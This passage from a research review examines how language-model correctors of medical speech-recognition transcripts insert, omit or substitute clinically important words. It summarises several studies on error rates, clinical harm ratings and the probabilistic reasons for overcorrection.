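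A second model, the open-weight Voxtral-Small-24B, did not show the same pattern. It seldom changed anything when it corrected its own drafts without audio, and it improved only 1.5% to 3.8% of the faulty ones, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini. Giving it the recording increased repairs in all six comparisons. Damage decreased on the medical recordings but increased in three of the four Russian comparisons. The audio therefore seems to restrain a model that edits too freely, but the evidence for this comes only from Gemini.

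Access to the audio does not reliably prevent invented words either. On 96 medical recordings, Voxtral's control transcripts had a WER of 65.0%, up from 43.9% in its first drafts. Inserted words made up nearly all of the increase, and there was about one inserted word for every two words in the reference. The confidence interval for the change includes zero, so a few transcripts with very many insertions may be responsible.

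### Do the scores follow clinical impact?

All these counts treat errors as equal. This may matter little in practice if worse scores usually go with more dangerous mistakes, since WER would then be a reasonable stand-in for safety. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested this with two clinicians in *WER is Unaware*.

The researchers took patients' remarks from 42 conversations. Half were real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, in which a language-model agent spoke to the patient and Google's Chirp transcribed the audio. The rest came from the UK set of acted consultations and were transcribed by Deepgram's Nova-3. The researchers left out remarks that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly and deliberately included more of the badly garbled ones. This left 298 pairs of correct and incorrect text.

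Two ophthalmologists read each pair along with the preceding lines of conversation. They judged whether someone with only the faulty transcript would understand the patient's condition differently, and labeled each pair as no change, a change with minimal clinical impact, or a change with significant impact. They agreed on 79% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.54. Most disagreements were between no change and minimal impact, and the ophthalmologists settled them in discussion.

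After removing fillers, the team compared these labels with 28 automatic scores on the 278 pairs that still differed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.21 for WER. Scores based on shared phrases did about as badly, and one of them, BLEU-4, reached only 0.13, ignoring its sign. The best result, 0.42, came from a small language model that estimates whether two sentences imply each other. On average, WER was only about 15 points higher for remarks with significant errors than for those with harmless ones.

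In one pair of replies, the one with the lower WER had the more serious error. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient said "Not throat" but felt something in the lips. The recogniser turned "Not throat" into "not so". The clinicians rated this error as significant because a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The 17-word reply had a WER of only 11.8%, and half of that came from an extra "I", which counted as much as the loss of "throat". Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". That reply had a WER of 33.3% and no clinical impact.

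Small words can also change what a transcript records about substance use. The instructions for the clinicians included a made-up patient who smokes occasionally but says "I don't vape or anything", which becomes "and vape anything" in the faulty transcript. The patient now seems to vape, mostly because the negation is missing. The researchers classed the error as having minimal impact because either version identifies the patient as a smoker.

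The correlations might be stronger in ordinary use, because the study left out perfect transcripts, which have a WER of zero and no clinical impact and are where the two measures agree most easily. The sample is also small and unusually error-prone, with an average WER of about 50%, and eye specialists judged general-practice conversations. The mistakes came from recognisers, not correctors, and the results do not separate additions and omissions from wrong words. Still, a correlation of 0.21 is too weak for a lower WER to prove that a transcript is safer.

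Ellis and colleagues also tuned a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign the clinicians' labels. On 50 held-out pairs, it matched the agreed label 90% of the time. The model was given the correct text, so it was grading differences rather than finding errors in a transcript by itself. Such grading could help evaluators who already have a reference, but several other models agreed much less well with the clinicians when given the same prompt.

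### What an evaluation should publish

Kudryavtsev and colleagues recommend reporting the break-rate and the three components next to WER. To identify additions and omissions, an evaluation needs a finer table, with the state of every reference word before and after correction. If the three morphine transcripts came from three patients, the table for their 39 reference words would be:

| In the raw transcript | Correct after correction | Substituted after correction | Omitted after correction |
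|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| Substituted | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Omitted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inserted words need a separate line. The corrector removed three, kept none and added one. The pooled WER improves, but the top row and the new insertion together show all four words the corrector got wrong.

The same counts for medical terms, by category, would show whether a corrector adds drugs or drops measurements. Several other details make such counts usable:

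- the total in each category before correction
- the number of words that changed from one wrong form to another, with every case that involves a drug or a number listed in full
- the break-rate, with the number of error-free inputs behind it
- the results for each transcript
- the version of the extractor or term list, and the rules for compounds, fillers and numbers
- clinicians' ratings of the possible harm from each introduced error

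Evaluators should also release the three texts themselves wherever privacy allows. The Nigerian, UK and US consultations were all acted, so patient confidentiality would not have prevented their release.

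## Do newer correctors still introduce clinical errors?

Newer correctors still introduce clinical errors, but in the most detailed recent test the corrector fixed many more than it made. In their October 2026 surgical study, O'Kane and colleagues tracked each clinically significant error from the raw transcript to the corrected one. GPT-5 fixed 51 of the 89 errors in the raw transcripts, left the other 38 in place and introduced four new ones.

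### A hundred surgical case reports

One of the researchers read aloud 100 case reports from open-access surgical journals, 32,897 words in total. Each describes how a patient came to need surgery, the operation and the early recovery. Two colleagues compared 20 of the recordings with the written texts and found two wrong words in 5,932, so misreading can't explain many of the later errors.

Seven systems transcribed the recordings. Three are commercial products: the dictation program Dragon Medical One and the clinical scribes Heidi Health and Tortus. The other four, including GPT-4o Transcribe, are recognisers that developers can build into their own software. An eighth system used GPT-5 to correct GPT-4o Transcribe's output. GPT-5 worked from the text alone, with instructions to replace sound-alike errors with the correct medical term and never to add information.

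Two reviewers graded the errors on a scale adapted from an early study of dictated radiology reports. The top grade, Class 3, is for errors that change the meaning in a way not obvious on first reading. A Class 3 error counted as clinically significant if it could mislead a reader and affect the patient's care. The reviewers agreed on 96.6% of these judgements (Cohen's kappa 0.92), and a third reviewer settled the rest.

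This definition excludes mistakes that any reader would spot, even if the word is important. But the reviewers knew the correct text when they decided which mistakes were obvious. They did not test whether a clinician who saw only the transcript would notice the errors.

| System | Median WER | Clinically significant errors | Transcripts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.9% | 145 | 68% |
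| Dragon Medical One | 12.8% | 177 | 68% |
| Tortus | 11.5% | 143 | 62% |
| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 89 | 54% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3% | 89 | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3% | 87 | 48% |
| Whisper | 11.7% | 77 | 44% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1% | 42 | 30% |

Correction cut the share of transcripts with a clinically significant error from 53% to 30%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.58). It also seems to have weakened the effect of length. With uncorrected GPT-4o Transcribe, each additional 100 words multiplied the odds of such an error by 2.65. After correction, there was no significant link with length.

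The advantage over the best uncorrected recogniser is less certain. Whisper had a clinically significant error in 44% of its transcripts, but the gap between 44% and 30% was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. However, Whisper invented content in five transcripts, such as a closing "Thank you for watching!"

The table also supports the earlier doubts about using word error rate (WER) to measure safety. Heidi Health had a much lower WER than uncorrected GPT-4o Transcribe, yet each made 89 clinically significant errors. Whisper made fewer than either, with a higher WER.

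A score limited to medical vocabulary would have exaggerated the benefit of correction. The median score based on SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, fell from 19.4% to 3.6%, a drop of about four fifths, while clinically significant errors fell by only about half.

### What GPT-5 fixed and what it missed

GPT-5 did best when the rest of the report indicated the right correction. For example, it could often fix a wrong dosing unit because the drug name and the size of the dose left only one sensible unit.

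The rest of a transcript rarely shows whether a number is right. GPT-5 left "6%" uncorrected where it should have been "60%" because nothing else in the text indicated the right figure. It also had no recording to check. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that another model was less likely to introduce errors into a correct transcript when it had access to the audio. Details the recogniser had left out were similarly hard to recover.

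In another example from the surgical study, a 300 mg dose of aspirin became 75 mg. Doctors prescribe both doses, for different purposes, so the wrong one would not look strange to a corrector or a reader. The researchers judged this substitution easy to miss but did not measure whether it was.

### The four new errors

In one of the new errors, GPT-5 replaced "malformation", which means a structural abnormality, with "malignant", which describes a cancer. A later reader could believe that the patient had a cancer nobody had diagnosed.

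GPT-5 introduced four errors in 100 reports, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about one to ten per 100. These four make up about a tenth of the 42 clinically significant errors left in the corrected transcripts, so most of the danger came from recogniser mistakes that GPT-5 had not repaired.

"Newly introduced" may also be slightly broader in this study than "introduced" is elsewhere. The researchers tracked only clinically significant errors, which by definition are not obvious, so a swap like the one that turned a misspelt antifungal into OxyContin could count as new. This way of counting makes sense for patient safety, because the correction would have made a visible mistake look normal.

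The researchers also searched all the transcripts for invented content and found none in the 100 that GPT-5 had corrected. They caught insertions as small as one word, such as "therapeutic" before "abscess" in one of Whisper's transcripts. The result is reassuring after the rise in inserted drug names in the Nigerian consultations, but zero cases in 100 transcripts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. A surgeon's finished prose also gives a corrector fewer gaps to fill than a conversation full of interruptions and half-sentences.

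Omissions are harder to assess. The published results combine them with other errors, so they don't show whether GPT-5 dropped anything the recogniser had transcribed correctly.

### How much harm could the errors do?

The reviewers rated each clinically significant error on a four-level scale aligned with NHS England's scale for safety incidents: low harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. They considered what could plausibly happen if nobody corrected the error and someone acted on it. These are ratings of potential harm, since the case reports were already published and no patient's care depended on the transcripts.

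Across all eight systems, 53 of the 849 clinically significant errors, or about 6%, fell into the two highest severity levels. Errors in the type or dose of a medicine made up 13% of all clinically significant errors but 40% of these severe ones. Laboratory and other test results accounted for 30% of the severe errors. A corrector that repairs anatomical terms well but misses dose errors could lower the error count without removing many of the severe errors.

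### Would the benefit carry over to a clinic?

The conditions favoured accuracy because a single speaker read prepared text with no interruptions or background noise. The researchers expect higher error rates in a busy hospital. More errors in the raw transcript would give a corrector more to fix but less reliable context to work from.

Some of the case reports may also have been in GPT-5's training data, because they were public. If so, it could have restored garbled sentences partly from memorized text, which it couldn't do with a new patient's record. The surviving numerical errors suggest that it wasn't simply reproducing the reports, since a model that had memorized the text should have produced the correct figure of 60%. Memorization could still have helped with more predictable phrases.

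An earlier study by the same group shows how much results can vary between specialties. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, recorded 200 summaries of orthodontic diagnoses and treatment plans. GPT-4o corrected the output of GPT-4o Transcribe, for instance by changing "uninterrupted" teeth back to "unerupted" teeth. The median error rate for clinical terms fell from 7.7% to 3.5%.

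The orthodontic transcripts corrected by GPT-4o contained four clinically significant errors when the recordings were clean and ten when they had background noise. Per word, the clean figure is about a fourteenth of the rate in the surgical transcripts corrected by GPT-5, a newer model. The difference probably has more to do with the material than with the corrector. The surgical reports cover many specialties, and in that study GPT-4o Transcribe made far more mistakes in medical terms before any correction. The orthodontic counts include both errors that GPT-4o missed and any that it introduced.

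### Dropped direction cues in medical lectures

A much smaller study offers clearer evidence of omissions. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AI_LectureNote*, tested student-built software that turns recorded medical lectures into study notes. Korean lecturers use many English medical terms, which speech recognisers often write in Korean letters. The software uses a language model to tidy the wording and then put the English terms back into the Latin alphabet.

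Its purpose was to make the transcripts easier to read, which gives the model much more freedom than a clinical corrector should have. The average word error rate roughly doubled, from 30% to 58% with one recogniser and from 31% to 61% with the other, largely because the model reworded the transcripts.

The researchers recorded four lectures, on diuretics, acute inflammation, anthrax and anticancer drugs. They transcribed the lectures with two OpenAI speech recognisers, whisper-1 and GPT-4o Transcribe, and ran both sets of transcripts through the same correction software. One researcher then checked 101 sentences that contained a direction cue, such as "hypo-" (too low) or "hyper-" (too high), where a mix-up can reverse the treatment.

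| Transcript | Wrong cue | Omitted cue | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| whisper-1, raw | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| whisper-1, corrected | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, raw | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Neither raw transcript omitted a cue, so every omission arose during correction, although some of the dropped cues may already have been wrong. With GPT-4o Transcribe, correction reduced the number of wrong cues from 11 to 9, but the corrected version is worse once omissions are counted. Similarly, the Nigerian consultations had fewer wrong medication names after correction but more added ones.

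The researchers also instructed GPT-4o Transcribe to write English terms in English, with no correction afterwards. It got nine cues wrong and omitted none. This reduced wrong cues as much as correction did, without the omissions that correction introduced, but the recogniser did not use the Latin alphabet more often overall.

### Telling the two sources of error apart

Lee and colleagues used the two recognisers to work out where the errors came from. The corrector is a likely source of mistakes that appear with both recognisers, while it probably passed on those that appear with only one from the input.

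Of the 15 distinct direction failures in the two corrected versions, nine appeared in both. In several of those nine sentences, every raw transcript was right, and both corrections changed the cue to the same wrong value. For example, a statement about preventing hypokalaemia (low blood potassium) became one about preventing hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium).

Other changes of meaning depended more on the input. The researcher found them in 34 of 282 sentences in one corrected version and 36 in the other, but only 13 sentences had them in both. In the inflammation lecture, replacing whisper-1 with GPT-4o Transcribe cut the number from 10 to 3. Many of the whisper-1 failures were errors carried over from the transcript, such as "lipocyte" for "lymphocyte", a white blood cell.

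The model also added ibuprofen, which the lecturer had not mentioned, to a passage on ototoxicity (damage to hearing). A check that looks only for misspelt or nonexistent medicines would miss this error because ibuprofen is a real drug.

The software also repaired some serious mistakes. In the anthrax lecture, it corrected whisper-1's "Annihilation" to "Inhalation", which is one of the ways people catch the disease.

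These results show that such errors can happen, but there is too little data to estimate how often. The test covered only four lectures by two speakers, and most of the direction failures came from the lecture on diuretics. A single researcher, who had also helped develop the software, wrote the labels in one pass, and nobody checked them. The increase from zero omissions to three or four in 101 sentences could also be due to chance. The test took place in 2026, but the team deliberately kept the software's original prompts, so it provides little evidence of how a current model would behave under strict instructions to preserve every word.

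### Omissions when a language model hears the recording

Some language models can transcribe audio directly, without a separate recogniser. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, tested Google's NotebookLM on 12 consultations between medical students and people trained to play a patient. NotebookLM was transcribing audio rather than correcting a transcript, but its mix of errors is a useful comparison.

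In an average consultation of 2,226 words, NotebookLM omitted 51 words, substituted 22 and inserted nine. It dropped 5.5% of the patients' words, compared with 1.2% of the students', and a patient's own words are often the only source for details such as drinking habits.

Most of these omissions seem to have come from poor audio rather than from the language models. The original recordings used a ceiling microphone, and speakers sometimes talked over each other. Two people re-enacted six of the consultations from the reference transcripts in a quiet room, close to a microphone and without overlapping speech. Average omissions fell from 56 to eight. The published totals imply that substitutions stayed at about 15, so wrong words became more common than omissions when the audio was clear.

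A text-only corrector has no access to the recording, so a patient's quiet speech can't cause it to drop a correctly transcribed word. Any such omission must come from how it processes the text. The proportions Nolan and Burke found therefore can't predict what a corrector will add or omit.

Errors in small words also matter less than the raw counts suggest. Of the roughly 82 errors per consultation, the researchers judged that about 19 words or phrases changed the intended meaning, and eight of those involved medical terms. Giving NotebookLM the expected medical terms did not reduce its errors. The study used a mid-2025 version of the product and a single clinical scenario.

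### Larger studies with fewer details

Other clinical studies from 2026 mostly report whether the final text improved, without separating errors the corrector introduced from those carried over from the transcript. The largest is a Korean study, *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* (Oh, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2026). Four nurses read 23,652 nursing notes aloud, GPT-4o Transcribe transcribed them, and language models corrected the text under instructions not to translate, summarise or paraphrase.

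The researchers separately examined 3,474 notes containing drug names, where the raw transcripts had a character error rate of 32.3%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reduced it to 16.2%, and to 8.4% when a dictionary of medical terms had first replaced known Korean spellings with English ones.

Those are large gains on a safety-critical part of the record, but they don't measure how many drug errors disappeared. A correct drug name written in Korean letters counts as wrong when the reference has it in English, so much of the improvement comes from changing the alphabet. That improvement could obscure a smaller number of cases in which the model chose the wrong drug. Oh and colleagues argue that using the dictionary first prevents the model from rewriting English terms as unrelated words, but they did not count how often that happened with or without the dictionary.

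A Taiwanese study of pathology reports has the opposite problem, because it counted factual errors without identifying whether they came from the speech recogniser or the language model. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models transcripts of mixed Chinese and English dictation and asked them to write English reports using only information in the transcript. The best model, Qwen2, made factual errors in 20 of 125 reports, and the worst, Gemma 2, in 108. Gemma 2 also added irrelevant text, such as comments or instructions, to 102 reports.

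*Beyond WER* (2026) describes a way to trace errors in a clinical note back to the recogniser. The researchers transcribe clean and degraded recordings of the same consultation, then give both transcripts to the same note-writing model with the same settings. In one example, the patient complains only of a dull ache in the right ankle, but the transcript of the noisy recording adds a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin". Such additions can put symptoms or medicines that nobody mentioned into the note. A similar comparison could separate the errors a corrector introduces from those it passes on. If the corrector were also run on the reference transcript, any clinical error in that output would have come from the corrector.

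### Drug routes, substance use and vital signs

None of these newer studies tests whether the changes in the Nigerian consultations occur elsewhere. In the surgical study, O'Kane and colleagues sorted clinically significant errors by subject, with one category for the type and dose of a medicine but none for its route. They put an oxygen saturation of 99% that became 90% under complications and clinical course, not with other vital signs. Substance use has no category of its own, and the published percentages combine all eight systems.

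The Korean study groups drug-related notes together, without separate figures for routes or doses. Lin and colleagues put wrong measurements in the same category as wrong organ names. Almost the only before-and-after counts for drug routes, substance use and vital signs still come from the 25 Nigerian consultations.

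## Why does a corrector add or drop words?

A corrector without the audio can use only the raw transcript and the language patterns it learned in training. When the transcript contains an unusual phrase, the speaker may have said it, or the recogniser may have misheard a more common one. Probability theory describes the choice between these explanations well and accounts for several of the errors in earlier sections. However, researchers have tested this account on correctors only indirectly, and some added and dropped words have simpler causes, such as a prompt that encourages them.

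### Choosing the most probable text

The standard account treats the recogniser as a noisy channel, which takes in the spoken words and puts out a possibly damaged copy. An ideal corrector chooses the text y that maximises

P(y) × P(raw transcript | y)

P(y) is the probability of the text y before anyone looks at the transcript. P(raw transcript | y) is the probability that the recogniser would produce this transcript if someone had said y. In *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts*, Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues (2023) derive the formula from Bayes' rule for scanned documents, where the channel is software that reads printed text.

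Suppose a doctor says "no known allergies" and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. Suppose also that the stock phrase "no known drug allergies" is 20 times as common, and that the recogniser drops "drug" from it 5% of the time. These numbers are invented.

| Candidate text y | P(y) | P(raw transcript given y) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| no known allergies | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |
| no known **drug** allergies | 0.0020 | 0.05 | 0.00010 |

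The corrector changes "no known allergies" to "no known drug allergies" because the longer phrase is more common. This adds a word nobody said, and the record no longer rules out an allergy to latex or peanuts. If the shorter phrase were more common, the same calculation could lead the corrector to delete "drug" from a sentence that had it.

If these are the only two candidates, doctors said the longer phrase in about 53% of the cases that produce this transcript. Adding "drug" is therefore the better guess, but in the other 47% it puts a word in the record that the doctor didn't say.

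The result depends on how often the recogniser makes mistakes. If it dropped "drug" only 1% of the time, the second product would fall to 0.00002 and the corrector would leave the transcript unchanged. A corrector that edits as if every recogniser were poor will therefore damage the output of a good one. That fits the Nigerian, UK and US results, and *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems* (2024) reports the same pattern. On the easier of two test sets, GPT-3.5 lowered the word error rate (WER) of Whisper's smallest model from 8.51% to 6.65%, but raised that of Whisper Large V3 from 3.11% to 3.34%.

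Language models generate the corrected text word by word, without calculating these two factors separately. The formula only describes what a good answer would have to balance. Some older correctors learned the second factor from data, such as the one in *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2018), which trained on pairs of recogniser output and reference transcripts. A general-purpose model given only a prompt has had no such training on the recogniser whose text it is correcting.

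### Does common text really win?

*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper on how next-word prediction shapes language models, directly tested whether P(y) affects a model's answers. Its tasks have one right answer, but accuracy still depended on how common that answer was. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker effect in o1, an early reasoning model. Neither test involved speech, and both models are now old.

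There is less evidence from correctors themselves. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, a model changed a correct "teased" to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its fine-tuning data, and forms of "tease" appeared seven times. The paper suggests this difference as a possible reason for the change, based on this single example.

Kudryavtsev and colleagues ran a larger test on synthetic Russian speech about science. When Gemini corrected its own drafts without the audio, the share of specialist terms that appeared in the text fell from 69.0% to 66.1%. Character errors nearly quadrupled while word errors only doubled, which suggests that the model was replacing whole words rather than respelling them. But when the input came from a separate recogniser, correction without audio raised the share of specialist terms by two percentage points, so a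 model's knowledge of what people usually say can restore rare terms as well as erase them.

The probability account also suggests that adding words should be riskier than removing them. An extra word is already in the transcript and often fits badly with its neighbours, but the corrector has to guess a missing word. The Frisian results in Hao and colleagues fit this. On the public recordings, GPT-5.1 correctly restored 130 missing words and wrongly added 115, so 53% of its additions were right. It correctly removed 245 extra words and wrongly dropped 26, so 90% of its removals were right. Some of the wrong additions may come from splitting compound words, and nobody has repeated the comparison on clinical speech.

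### Drugs, numbers and drinking

Prescriptions follow a pattern of drug, dose, route and frequency. When one of these is missing, filling it in can make the sentence more probable. The best measurements of this slot-filling come from *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), in which small open models rewrote simulated patients' accounts as clinical case descriptions, with instructions to keep every number and add nothing.

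The models still invented details. They added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the patient's account to 8% of rewrites when the account was in clinical language, 19% when it dwelt on family and tradition, and 29% when it dwelt on money and work. About a third of the rewrites of these more personal accounts also gave a numeric age that the patient had not stated, and it was off by a median of eight years. One model invented details in 5% of its rewrites and another in 39%, with the rest in between.

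Slot-filling is still conjecture for transcript correction, because rewriting gives a model much more freedom than correcting does and these figures don't separate doses from vital signs. The Nigerian consultations also fit the explanation badly. Wrongly inserted drug names rose after correction, but wrongly inserted routes fell, when they should have risen if slot-filling were the main effect.

Numbers pose the opposite problem, because the context rarely favours one value over another. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a scanner that misreads "Total" as "otai", which has few plausible corrections, and 0.45 as 0.46, which has many. They calculated how often an ideal corrector, given the scanner's true error rates and the true frequency of every word, would still choose the wrong word. With realistic scanning errors, the rate was 8.4% for receipts and 7.1% for forms, which both contain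 many numbers, and lower for all three collections made up mostly of ordinary words. Their corrector did not use the surrounding text, which would help with "Total" but seldom with a price.

A pulse of 112 and a pulse of 121 are about equally plausible, so a corrector has little basis for changing the one the recogniser wrote. This explains why wrong numbers survived correction in the surgical reports, but not why a corrector would drop or alter a correct number. It might replace a correct 112 with 72 because normal readings are more common than abnormal ones, though no study has tested this.

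Any explanation of why correctors add or drop words about substance use is conjecture. Patients talk about it in slang and half-sentences. "Coke" may mean a soft drink or cocaine, and "a few most nights" makes sense only after a question about alcohol. A corrector instructed to make terms fit the medical context might replace a vague word with a clinical one, or remove a fragment that seems meaningless. Doctors also tend to ask about smoking, alcohol and drugs together, so a mention of one makes the others more probable.

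Singh and colleagues offer some indirect support. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts in accounts written in clinical language, but only 84% and 81% in the two kinds of personal account. Personal language therefore seems harder for a model to restate completely. However, a language model counted the facts, and no clinician checked the counts.

### What the prompt permits

Li and Mu (2024), in *Searching for Best Practices in Medical Transcription with Large Language Model*, explicitly allowed a GPT model to add and delete words when it corrected transcripts. Whisper had produced the transcripts from five recordings, each about three minutes long, of a doctor with an Indian accent dictating cardiology notes. Li and Mu prompted the model to replace the words most likely to be wrong, favour cardiology terms and leave correct text alone. They also included the line "You can also add words or delete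 words."

In one prescription, the doctor said "amiodarone 200 mg p.o. daily", according to the reference transcript. The recogniser transcribed this as "amino 2 and will be on POO daily", which the model changed to "amiodarone and will be on PO (per os) daily".

The correction correctly recovers the name of a heart-rhythm drug from a fragment, but it drops the "2", which was all that remained of the 200 mg dose. The model's accompanying explanation treats "amino 2" as a garbled form of the drug's name, which would leave the digit with no role. The correction also adds "per os", Latin for "by mouth", which is harmless because it only spells out the abbreviation, but nobody said those words. It leaves in the recogniser's own insertion, "and will be on".

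Li and Mu describe all three of the sentence's corrections as correct in their wording. Their list of key terms for this recording includes amiodarone and "p.o." but no doses, so their medical score improves. The usual count of word errors for the full sentence falls from eight to seven. Losing the "2" doesn't add an error, because it was already wrong. A reviewer who had only the corrected sentence would see a real drug and a real route, but no sign that the doctor had stated a dose.

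Another of Li and Mu's examples is harder to explain by probability. The recogniser correctly wrote "no bleeding or hematoma" about a pacemaker site, and the model changed "hematoma" (a pool of blood under the skin) to "ecchymosis" (a bruise), even though "bleeding or hematoma" is a stock phrase that occurs twice more in the same transcript. The prompt may have caused the change by asking for the words most likely to be wrong, which implies that some words are wrong. Li and Mu did not try a prompt without that request, or one without the permission to add and delete words, so neither effect has been properly tested.

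Kudryavtsev and colleagues told their corrector not to add or delete words, but it still spoiled correct transcripts. The best controlled comparison of instructions comes from general writing. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models revise personal narratives and measured how far 13 features of style moved. The average shift was 1.11 standard deviations when the models were asked to improve the text and about the same, 1.16, when they were asked only to rewrite it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift to 0.76, which is clearly better but still large.

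In a transcript, this smoothing would remove repetitions, hesitations and informal words. Marie, Bertin and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization*, tried to prevent this in transcripts of calls to people who had recently attempted suicide. They instructed their corrector to keep words like "euh" and "ouais", because hesitation can reveal a patient's emotional state. They do not report results without that instruction.

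The layout of a prompt can affect how many errors a corrector makes. In *Experiments with correction of speech recognition output with LLMs*, Shmyrev describes tests on Russian telephone calls in which changing the prompt format lowered WER from 26% to 16%. The uncorrected transcripts had a WER of 15.9%, so the better format mostly stopped the corrector from making them worse.

### When a model does more than correct

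The most extreme figures come from the baseline test in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*. The researchers simply asked DeepSeek v2 to correct the text and return only the result, and they accepted every output. The speech was Chinese, so the rates count characters rather than words.

| Error | Before correction | After the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 4.65% | 9.76% |
| Omissions | 0.29% | 4.56% |
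| Insertions | 0.12% | 38.76% |
| Total | 5.06% | 53.10% |

Inserted text causes most of the damage. The paper's English examples suggest that much of it had little to do with choosing a plausible word. One output began with "This answer is:" before repeating the sentence. Another continued a passage from a novel with an invented quotation, and another kept repeating the word "two". For a question about a hotel, the output was a refusal instead of a correction. One output was blank, which scores as an omission of every word in the sentence.

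The researchers did not count how often each kind of failure occurred, so a few very long outputs could account for much of the 38.76%. In their next test, the model first classified each sentence as containing an error or not, and the sentences it classified as error-free were left unchanged. Insertions fell to 2.10% and omissions to 1.62%. Many of the extra words must therefore have come from sentences that the model would classify as error-free if it checked them first.

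Failures this crude are probably rarer now. DeepSeek v2 dates from 2024, and O'Kane and colleagues found no invented content in 100 surgical transcripts that GPT-5 had corrected. Such failures are also easy to catch by checking the transcript's length, though that check is unlikely to reveal a single added drug name.

### Short segments

The corrector in *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* worked on ten lines at a time. If a patient names a drug early in the consultation and the recogniser garbles the name 40 lines later, a corrector that receives only the later lines can't match it to the earlier mention. An answer such as "a few" may also reach the corrector without its question. The evidence is mixed on whether short segments cause correctors to add or drop words.

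In the cardiology study, correcting one sentence at a time gave a lower WER than correcting the whole transcript on all five recordings. The average WER was 35.8% before correction, 32.4% with the whole transcript and 28.4% sentence by sentence. In Shmyrev's tests, splitting the calls into ten-line pieces barely changed the result, which was 14.8% with splitting and 14.6% without.

*Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations between children and clinicians during autism assessments. Giving the corrector the previous one or three remarks as context raised WER with every recogniser tested. The researchers suspect that errors in those remarks misled the corrector. The training method may have contributed, because the model was trained with accurate earlier remarks but tested with faulty ones.

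A compromise is to correct a short segment while giving the model the whole transcript for reference. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes a system that does this and reports better accuracy on very long transcripts. None of these studies counts insertions and omissions separately for different segment lengths, so it is unknown how short segments affect either error.

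### Lost confidence scores

A recogniser usually computes a confidence score for each word, but a plain transcript leaves the scores out. The corrector receives the same "hematoma" whether the recogniser's confidence was 99% or 40%. Without the score, it lacks its best evidence about P(raw transcript | y) for that word.

*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* tested the effect of adding the speech recognizer's confidence scores to the transcript that the corrector receives. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a Llama model on the speech of people with Parkinson's disease. One version received only the words, while the other also received a score after each word, as in "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", which should become "how many refills".

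They then tried both on recordings from a different database, of speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy. The raw transcripts had a WER of 10.83%. Correction without scores nearly doubled it, to 20.01%, while correction with scores lowered it slightly, to 10.58%. The 10.58% came from the best of 12 ways of calculating the scores, but even the worst gave 12.56%.

The confidence scores did not always help. On sentences that many of the Parkinson's speakers had read aloud, the version without them had a slightly lower WER, 4.69% against 4.95%. Recognisers can also give wrong words high scores, and words they leave out have no score at all. The study reports only total error rates, so it is evidence that losing the scores causes overcorrection in general, but not that it causes added or dropped words in particular.

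## Do human reviewers miss additions and omissions more often than wrong words?

No published study appears to have tested this on corrected transcripts. In studies of other medical texts, reviewers missed many errors of every kind but did not consistently miss additions and omissions more often than wrong words. The best evidence for a difference comes from dictated notes, where the physicians who signed them fixed a larger share of the remaining wrong words than of the remaining additions and omissions.

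### What each error leaves on the page

Reviewers may miss additions and omissions more often than wrong words because those errors are harder to see. A wrong word often doesn't fit its context, such as "more fine" in place of "morphine" in a prescription. Text that a language model adds is usually fluent, so it looks like the text around it. An omission leaves no word for a reader scanning for mistakes to notice.

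But this compares an obvious substitution with a well-hidden insertion. Correctors remove many of the obvious ones, so the wrong words left in a corrected transcript are more likely to be plausible. A pulse of 121 instead of 112 is no easier to notice than an invented drug. O'Kane and colleagues also thought subtle changes to numbers were hard to spot, though they didn't test this.

Omissions sometimes leave a trace. "Half a bottle most nights" makes a reader wonder what was in the bottle. If the corrector had dropped the whole remark, the text would read "morphine ten milligrams daily, pulse 112", which looks complete.

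### Four readers of the morphine sentence

The errors a reader can notice also depend on what other material the reader has. The next table illustrates this with the invented sentence from earlier, "morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle of wine most nights, pulse 112". Its entries come from reasoning about the example, not from an experiment.

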